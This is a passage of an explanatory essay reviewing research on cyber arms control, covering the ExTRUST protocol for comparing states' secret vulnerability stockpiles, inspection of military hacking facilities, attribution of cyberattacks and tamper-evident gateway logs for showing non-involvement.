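| Nobody can withdraw or alter an entry | Conditionally | Yes |
| There are no false matches | Yes | Yes |

They also assume that all parties but one may cheat, and that cheats may break the rules as well as eavesdrop.

The prototype used a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter and that every participant holds in full. The "conditional" verdicts hold unless one side gains control of most of the network. Each state would add its hashes to the record, and any state could search it for duplicates. But a state could also hash likely identifiers on its own computers and search its copy for them without anyone noticing. It could also fake a match by resubmitting a rival's hash as its own.

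Reinhold and colleagues estimate that there are about 2<sup>81</sup> possible identifiers, but an attacker interested in one program has far fewer to guess. The estimate counts almost any combination of up to three English words as a function name, while the attacker needs only the names in that program. With 100,000 functions and about 500 classes of weakness, there are 50 million candidates, which an ordinary computer can hash within minutes.

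The final version uses multi-party computation, so no state ever receives another's list, even in hashed form. It works as follows:

1. The states jointly determine the length of the longest list. Each fills its own list up to that length with random dummy entries.
2. For every entry, its owner invents two random keys, one meaning "match" and the other "no match".
3. The states' computers run a joint calculation on the concealed lists. It sorts all entries together, which puts identical ones side by side, and compares neighbours.
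4. The calculation releases one key for each entry, in shuffled order, to everyone. Only the owner of an entry knows what its key means.

With three or more participants, a state learns that somebody else has its flaw but not who. With two, the answer is obvious.

### Two invented stockpiles

Suppose two invented states, Arden and Borland, each hold three vulnerabilities in invented products.

| Arden's entry | Borland's entry | Real situation | Result |
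|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds write, MailGate 4, `parse_header` | Out-of-bounds write, MailGate 4, `parse_header` | Same flaw | Match |
| Use after free, NetBox 7, `close_session` | Expired pointer dereference, NetBox 7, `close_session` | Same flaw, classified differently | No match |
| SQL injection, PayDesk 3, `find_invoice` | SQL injection, PayDesk 3, `find_invoice` | Two flaws in the same function | False match |

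Arden gives its MailGate entry two keys, 41 for "no match" and 87 for "match". When 87 appears in the results, Arden knows that Borland has the flaw too. The number 87 means nothing to Borland, which learns of the match from one of its own keys. The real keys are 256 bits long, so two states are very unlikely to choose the same one.

In the second row, the states miss an opportunity because both go on hoarding a flaw they share. The third row could do more damage. Arden might disclose its PayDesk flaw, believing that Borland already knew about it, and Borland might keep a different flaw that still works.

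Reinhold and colleagues acknowledge that both missed and false matches can occur, and they prefer missed ones. A more detailed identifier would prevent some false matches, but it would also give two analysts more chances to describe the same flaw differently. They answer "yes" on false matches because hashes or keys are very unlikely to coincide by accident, but this reasoning does not cover two flaws with the same identifier.

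A bigger difficulty is that the team developed the identifier from entries in a public database and took the function names from published descriptions, which secret vulnerabilities don't have. Each state's analysts would have to write their own descriptions, and without the source code they might have to make up a name for the function. The team leaves to future work whether experts would independently arrive at the same identifier, so nobody knows yet how many real matches ExTRUST would find.

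### Running times

These are the reported running times in minutes.

| Vulnerabilities in the largest stock | 2 states | 5 states | 10 states | 15 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 14 | 62 | 146 |
| 500 | 4 | 31 | 134 | 314 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 49 | 210 | 492 |

To estimate how long ExTRUST would take to run, the team worked out how many operations it needs and timed a random calculation of about the same size on five servers, with delays like those of a long-distance connection. They did not time a comparison of actual lists. The estimate is reasonable because communication between the servers takes up most of the time, but it does not show that a finished system works.

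Even eight hours would be acceptable for a comparison that states make once a week. Doubling the number of states from five to ten makes a run take about four times as long. A larger group could pass the work to a few servers, provided the servers do not collude. Reinhold and colleagues suggest giving this task to neutral institutions, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's role in the Iran nuclear deal. States would then have to place some trust in outsiders, which the design was meant to avoid.

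### Guessing at a rival's stock

Multi-party computation prevents a state from testing guesses in private, but the state can still submit guesses as if they were its own vulnerabilities, because ExTRUST doesn't require proof that a submitted vulnerability exists. Suppose Arden suspects that Borland is reading its mail through MailGate. Arden could enter a few dozen plausible identifiers for that program. If one matched, Arden would learn which function to repair, and Borland might conclude that its vulnerability was no longer secret and give it up.

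Reinhold and colleagues describe such "informed guesses" as a weakness of the blockchain prototype, but do not return to them when they judge the final version. Better cryptography would not help, because multi-party computation guarantees only that a state learns no more than it would from an honest referee who saw all the lists, and that referee would also report a match for a lucky guess. The design does make large-scale guessing conspicuous. A state cannot withdraw its entries, and the longest list determines the size of every run, so a million guesses would slow the system for everyone, although a few dozen would pass unnoticed.

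Participants can see the length of the longest list, so when only two states take part, the one with the shorter list learns how many entries its rival has submitted. The two states could avoid this by agreeing on a generous fixed length, but runs would then take longer.

In the final version, states also can no longer check alone at any time. The team calls this a "weak limitation" because it prevents private guessing. It may matter more politically, since a state could refuse to take part in a run during a crisis, when the others would most want one. Protocols that tolerate so many cheating participants also cannot generally ensure that everyone receives the result, so one state might learn its matches and disconnect before the others learn theirs.

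### After a match

ExTRUST does not oblige states to disclose a vulnerability, and Reinhold and colleagues write only that states can consider doing so after a match. But a match improves the incentive to disclose, because the payoff table no longer applies to that flaw. If Arden discloses the MailGate vulnerability, Borland loses it too, so Arden need not fear that Borland will keep the advantage. Arden only has to prefer a fixed MailGate to one that both can attack.

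It may not, because the exploit might still work against a third country, and Arden could protect its own computers without telling the maker. Arden might also use the exploit at once, before Borland has the flaw fixed. Schulze and Reinhold had already warned that the short useful life of exploits encourages states to use them before they expire. The assumption that a shared flaw loses value is therefore most convincing when the participants are each other's main targets.

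States can also leave their best vulnerabilities off the list. They have some reason to include them, since a state can learn whether a rival has the same vulnerability only by submitting it. But the rival also learns of any match, and a state confident in its secret may not want to risk that. ExTRUST might therefore remove many ordinary shared vulnerabilities but not the ones states value most. It is more promising as an aid to national equities processes, because officials would learn from a match that a rival knows of a vulnerability, instead of having to guess.

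### How often do two parties find the same flaw?

ExTRUST can remove only vulnerabilities that appear in more than one stock, and outsiders cannot measure how many do. Researchers have instead estimated how often someone independently finds a vulnerability that others already know. In 2017 Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation put the rate at about 6% a year for one private stock of zero-day exploits. Herr, Schneier and Morris found 15 to 20% a year in a larger set of flaws reported to software makers. Both estimates predate AI systems that can search code for vulnerabilities by themselves.

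The discovery of software flaws has since sped up. The US vulnerability database recorded 45,207 flaws between January and 27 July 2026, almost as many as in all of 2025, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026).

It is less clear whether different people's AI tools find the same flaws. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bagnall, 2026) quotes a message from Clemens Lang of the software company Red Hat, who reported that several independent groups using language models were finding the same issue before its planned publication. Another participant in the discussion argued that such vulnerabilities should count as already public. A third disagreed, having sent about a dozen reports to one major project without hearing that any was a duplicate (Bagnall, 2026). These are anecdotes about open-source software, where everyone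 can search the same code, and they do not provide a new estimate of how often different people find the same flaws.

If AI tools tend to find the same flaws, the assumption behind ExTRUST becomes more plausible. A secret vulnerability is less valuable if a rival can find it with a similar model, and officials running an equities process should expect it to stay secret for less time. Many such vulnerabilities would also disappear without cooperation between states, because companies and volunteers would find and fix them first.

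The effect on stocks depends on how many vulnerabilities remain. *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, a blog post by the bug bounty company HackerOne, argues that fixing one flaw is real progress if a program has six but hardly noticeable if it has 6,000. If usable flaws are that common, two states may hold large stocks with little overlap, and each can quickly replace whatever it discloses.

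Total counts overstate how many flaws matter to attackers. The security firm VulnCheck attributed 1,061 vulnerabilities published in the first half of 2026 to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had exploited 14 of them (Joos, 2026, *AI finds plenty of security flaws*). That is 1.3%, about the same share as for all vulnerabilities disclosed in the period, according to CyberScoop (2026). States presumably stockpile unusually useful flaws, and no public data show whether AI has made it easier for others to find the same ones.

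Joos also reported that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws with AI, had by then produced more than 23,000 findings but only 126 published entries. Reinhold and colleagues had suggested letting bug bounty programmes submit their discoveries to ExTRUST, and unpublished AI findings could be submitted the same way. A state that saw a match would learn that its vulnerability would probably not stay secret for long, which is a reason to disclose it but also a reason to use it first.

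AI might also reduce the need for stocks. A state that can use a model to search a target's software for vulnerabilities when it plans an operation does not need to store many in advance. It could then submit a short, accurate list to ExTRUST without losing its ability to attack.

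## Checking compliance and showing non-involvement in an attack

ExTRUST compares only what states choose to submit, so an agreement to limit military hacking would also need checks on the units that do it. In *Verification in Cyberspace*, chapter 17 of the thesis, Reinhold and Reuter (2019) ask what inspectors could measure at such a unit's facility.

Inspectors under older treaties check where weapons are, count them, measure their properties or trace their sale. Because software is easy to copy and move, Reinhold and Reuter favour measurement. A treaty would set limits on properties that inspectors can measure in a facility's equipment and connections. Searching the computers for forbidden programs would be unreliable, since encryption tools can hide a program in what looks like empty disk space.

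### What inspectors could measure

The measurements below run roughly from the least to the most intrusive.

| Measurement | What it could reveal | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply and consumption | Rough size of the facility, and sudden growth | Civilian computing uses power too |
| Cooling capacity and heat output | Whether the declared power use is plausible | As for power |
| Bandwidth and current data flow | How much data the facility can exchange | A backup and a theft of data may look alike |
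| Links to outside networks | Routes by which traffic can leave | Does not show what a link is for |
| Maintenance staff | Scale of the operation | The hackers may work elsewhere |
| Processor and storage capacity | A closer estimate of computing power | Inspectors need access to the machines |
| Connection records | Which networks communicate, when and how much | Exposes secret contacts |
| Packet inspection | Type and content of traffic, including known exploits | Exposes secrets, and encryption hides content |

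Power, cooling and cables are hard to disguise, and inspectors can measure them without touching the computers. Readings taken over several years are the most useful because they can show that a state is building something new. In 2013 the security firm Mandiant used the expansion of local network capacity as one piece of evidence that a Chinese army hacking unit worked in a particular area.

A facility's capacity does not show what it is used for. A ministry might double its power supply to run a larger email system, while a small team could write an attack program on laptops in an ordinary office. Reinhold and Reuter accept that these outside measurements cannot detect covert operations. Power limits also go out of date as computers become more efficient. If computing power per kilowatt doubled every three years, a facility that kept to a 10-kilowatt limit could do eight times as much work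 after nine years.

Monitoring the traffic would reveal more about what the facility does. Connection records show where traffic comes from and where it goes, and many organisations already keep them for their own security. Packet inspection also shows the contents, which inspectors could compare with public lists of known vulnerabilities to look for attempts to exploit them. A match would not prove a violation, because security testers use the same exploits on their own systems.

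Zero-day exploits would not be on the lists. Reinhold and Reuter suggest searching stored traffic again once a vulnerability becomes public, but they cite an estimate that zero-day exploits last 6.9 years on average, so inspectors would need to store a secret service's traffic for years. They would also need to keep its contents, because connection records alone would rarely reveal an exploit.

A state is unlikely to allow that, since the traffic would expose its informants, its operations and the weak points that the interviewed experts worried about. Recording only which networks communicated, instead of which devices, would expose less but also weaken the evidence. The chapter does not propose limits or test the measurements at a facility, so it supports the claim that inspectors have something to measure, but not that they could detect a violation.

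### Finding out who attacked

Attribution means working out who was behind an attack and convincing others of it. *Spotting the Bear* (Herpig and Reinhold 2018), chapter 11 of the thesis, distinguishes three audiences: a state's own government, its allies and the public. The government can use everything its intelligence services know, while allies may get part of it and the public gets the least. A state that wants to use force in self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter needs especially credible evidence.

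The technical work starts with the last computer in the chain, which is often all a victim can see at first. Investigators examine logs and any tools the attackers left behind. Attackers often reuse tools for years, and the code may contain traces of their language or working hours. Defenders can also set up a decoy system, called a honeypot, or plant a document that reports its new location after someone steals it.

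The victim can get stronger evidence by breaking into the server that controls the attack, but that server may belong to a third party. In a standard example, the attacker has hijacked a hospital's server, so a counterattack could harm patients.

Intelligence can provide evidence that the technical traces lack. The Dutch service AIVD had access to the network of the Russian hacking group Cozy Bear from at least 2014 to 2015, and watched it launch attacks on the US Democratic National Committee. AIVD could also view security camera footage from the group's offices and compare faces with photographs of known spies. Herpig and Reinhold say this is probably the strongest public proof of a Russian cyber operation.

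When a state publishes such proof, the attacker usually learns how to stop the surveillance that produced it. American intelligence agencies avoided this in their public report on Russian interference in the 2016 election by leaving out the hard evidence. Herpig and Reinhold say the report almost achieved the opposite of its aim, citing a poll in which 45% of American respondents either thought Russia had not tried to interfere or did not know. But a single poll doesn't show what people believed before the report, or whether more evidence would have changed their minds.

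On the geopolitical side, investigators look for a motive by asking who benefits from the attack, and then who would benefit if someone else took the blame. In a false-flag operation, the attacker plants clues that point to another country. Olympic Destroyer, an attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, reused technical elements from earlier North Korean operations, although investigators suspected Russia. Herpig and Reinhold argue that Russia could have gained either way, by damaging relations between the two Koreas or by demonstrating its power. Asking who benefits does little to identify the attacker if a suspect gains from every outcome, and it can lead governments to blame Russia by habit.

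### Records that could clear an accused state

In *Rethinking the Attribution Problem*, Reinhold (2018) proposed that an accused state provide records showing that its networks had no contact with the attack. The memo appeared in *Briefings from the Research Advisory Group*, a collection written for the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace (GCSC), an international expert body. Reinhold and Reuter (2023) developed the proposal further in *Preventing the Escalation of Cyber Conflicts*, which became chapter 15.

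The claim became more modest between the two versions. The memo claims "plausible proof" of non-involvement in its title but acknowledges in the text that the data offer "only partial exoneration". The later article aims only to "plausibly assure" non-involvement.

Two incidents motivated the design. After the attack on the Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, investigators suspected Iran and feared a second attempt. Saudi Arabia and Iran had had little official contact since a crowd attacked the Saudi embassy in Tehran in 2016. In December 2015, an attack on Ukrainian power companies cut power to up to 230,000 people for one to six hours. Ukraine's government and others quickly blamed Russian hackers because of the location of the attackers' internet addresses, which an outsider could have faked.

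In October 2020 the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers over the Ukrainian attacks and sanctioned a Russian government research institute over the malware used in Saudi Arabia. According to these findings, blaming the obvious suspect would have been correct in Ukraine but wrong in Saudi Arabia.

The system would record traffic at gateways, the machines through which data leaves a military or intelligence network. A gateway would store an entry like this invented one for each connection, but not the contents:

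| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Opened and closed | 3 March, 14:02:10 to 14:09:45 |
| Inside network | 203.0.113.0 |
| Outside network | 198.51.100.0 |
| Amount and type | 48 megabytes, web traffic |

The state has replaced the last of each address's four numbers with zero, so the entry identifies only a subnet, here a group of 256 addresses, and hides which computer was involved. This protects the state's secrets, but doing it to the outside address can make an innocent state look guilty. Several customers of a hosting company may share a subnet, so a harmless visit to one of them could match an attack that ran through another.

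The system would chain the entries together so that later changes are visible. The computer calculates a hash from the first entry, as ExTRUST does from an identifier. It then calculates each new hash from the next entry and the previous hash, and signs the results cryptographically. If someone alters the tenth entry, its hash changes, and so do all the later ones. The state would also store hashes of the logging software and its settings so that an inspector could check whether they had been changed. The memo proposed a blockchain for this, but the later version uses signed logs instead.

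Reinhold and Reuter leave the log under the control of the state that keeps it. A state with both the log and the signing keys could change an entry and rebuild the rest of the chain. If it gave a neutral body the newest hash every day, nobody could rewrite an old entry unnoticed, and the hash would reveal nothing about the log's contents. The state could still leave a connection out of the log when it happened.

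### How long to keep the logs

Reinhold and Reuter base the storage period on how long attackers usually remain undetected. They cite Mandiant figures of 146 days worldwide for 2016 and 56 days for 2019. They call these averages, but according to a news report carried by Fixed Intel, the 146 days are a median for 2015. *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's annual review, reports a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before (Kutscher, 2026).

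Fourteen days of logs would be far too few, because half of all intrusions last longer than that, and espionage tends to last longest. The median for espionage was 122 days, and attackers using the BRICKSTORM program stayed hidden for nearly 400. Kutscher warns that the common practice of deleting logs after 90 days leaves victims unable to see how such intruders got in. An accused state whose log covered only the day of the attack would likewise be unable to show that it had taken no part in preparations months earlier.

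A period of at least 400 days therefore seems sensible, and storage would not be a serious obstacle. If each entry takes 300 bytes, a network with ten million connections a day would produce 3 gigabytes daily, or 1.2 terabytes over 400 days.

The security of the gateways is a bigger concern. Kutscher reports that espionage groups now break into routers and similar devices at the edge of a network because these usually lack standard security monitoring. A third country that controlled a state's gateway could route an attack through it and tamper with the log entries before the system signed them.

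### A false accusation among four states

Reinhold and Reuter illustrate the system with four states. C attacks B through a hijacked computer in D. B can trace the attack only as far as that computer because time is short, D refuses to help, or D has no logs. A and B are already hostile to each other, so B accuses A and threatens to retaliate.

A then hands over its records for the period of the attack. B, or a neutral body such as a UN institution, searches them for connections to B, to D's network and to any suspected control servers. If A had contact with D, the analysts compare the times and amounts of data with those of the attack. If nothing links A to the attack, B has a reason to wait.

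The thesis describes this exchange inconsistently. In its step-by-step account, D finds that the intruder came from A's network, although C is supposed to be the attacker. D's logs should lead to C, or to another hijacked computer on the way. If D cooperates and has good logs, those logs are also more useful to B than A's, because they show where the connection to D came from. A's records matter most when D cannot or will not help.

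The same log can fit quite different events:

| What happened | A's log | What B can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| C attacked through D | No match | A's logged networks had no visible contact with the attack |
| A attacked from a logged military network | Match | Strong evidence against A |
| A attacked from a rented computer outside its logged networks | No match | Exactly the same as when C attacked |
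| C first hijacked a computer in A's military network | Match | A looks guilty although it is innocent |

A clean log shows only that the attack did not come through the networks it covers. How much this should reassure B depends on how often a guilty state would avoid those networks. Suppose B initially thinks there is a 60% chance that A is guilty, and that an innocent A would always have a clean log. If guilty states avoid their logged networks in one attack out of five, a clean log lowers B's estimate to 23%. If they do so in four out of five, the estimate falls only to 55%. Logging gives attackers a reason to use other networks, so the evidence may become weaker as more states adopt the system.

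### Ways to cheat

Reinhold and Reuter discuss several of these problems themselves. A state could use proxies, such as the "patriotic hackers" whom Russian intelligence is suspected of directing, or computers in another country. It could also set its logging software to ignore certain addresses, or leave a gateway out of the system.

Herpig and Reinhold concede that no technical measure can stop a determined state from using proxies. They hope that an officer who directs the proxies from a military network will leave traces there, and that long operations increase the chance of a mistake. But an officer can use an ordinary internet connection instead. They mention that an officer could also fly to another country with a laptop bought for a single attack.

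Missing entries are easier to detect if B recorded a connection that A left out. This works when A contacts B directly. In the four-state case, B's log contains only the address in D, so B would need D's records to notice the omission.

Using Tor, a network that conceals where a connection comes from, is less of a problem because A's gateways would still record any connection to Tor's entry servers. A could show that it had made none during the attack.

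The main reply to all of this is that a state has an interest in keeping its credibility. Investigators may eventually trace the attack, and if they find that the state falsified its records, nobody will believe its next log. This argument is reasonable for a state that expects to need the system again, but weaker for one planning a single very valuable attack or one that already denies well-documented operations with few consequences. It also relies on attribution, the problem the system was meant to get around. Slow attribution may be enough, though, because the log is needed within hours to help calm a crisis, while investigators can take months to check whether it was falsified.

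An innocent state might also refuse to hand over its log, because the entries that clear it of attacking B could reveal that it was spying on someone else. Reinhold and Reuter suggest shortening addresses and keeping separate lists, so that a state can release only the information relevant to one incident. But withholding more information requires the accuser to take more on trust.

### De-escalation without proof

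In *How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict* (2022), Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan known for his work on cooperation, offers advice that depends much less on establishing who did what. He recommends answering an attack with slightly less force than the attacker used. He advises governments to respond in private where possible, so that the other side can back down without humiliation. He also says that a victim should sometimes blame no one. When Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, Syria did not acknowledge the attack because any response would have risked dangerous escalation.

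Reinhold advises states to prepare by building cyberweapons they can switch off, making sure they can restrain their proxies, and keeping a hotline open. But hotlines can fail. China apparently cut off its military line to the United States twice, for long periods, to protest American actions.

Axelrod's measures would be cheaper than a log and would expose fewer secrets, but they are untested suggestions, and several of his examples come from conventional conflicts. A log could help when a government believes that a second attack on a chemical plant is imminent, because restraint is then hard to sustain. Axelrod notes that rivals can often see when conventional forces stand down but not when hackers do. Reinhold suggested in his 2018 memo that an accused state could offer a live view of its gateways during an attack, which would partly provide that missing visibility.

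The two approaches also depend on each other. A state needs a working channel to deliver its log, and a government that has already decided who is guilty may see a clean log as evidence of skilful deception. Axelrod warns about this bias, citing the reported second attack in the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964, which probably never happened but helped justify American escalation in Vietnam.

### Reinhold's work since the thesis

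Reinhold went on to work at CNTR, an arms control research cluster run jointly by PEASEC and the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF). According to PEASEC's publication list, his chapter on verification appeared in a new edition in 2024 with the same abstract. A revised version of his chapter on AI and cyberweapons came out in the same book.

Much of his other work has moved towards AI and dual use. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and Blanchard, 2025) covers the technical, legal and ethical sides of military AI and was written for a series of EU seminars on arms control. Reinhold also contributed to CNTR's annual reports on dual use (PRIF, 2024) and on AI and global security (PRIF, 2025). The 2025 CNTR report is closer to his earlier ideas because, according to PEASEC, it considers using AI to analyse the large amounts of data that verification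 produces.

Reinhold and Reuter said the next steps included building a working prototype of the logging system and simulating how much storage different networks would need. The two works PEASEC lists for 2025 and 2026 are instead about the growth of the undersea cable network and how civil society can help protect critical infrastructure.
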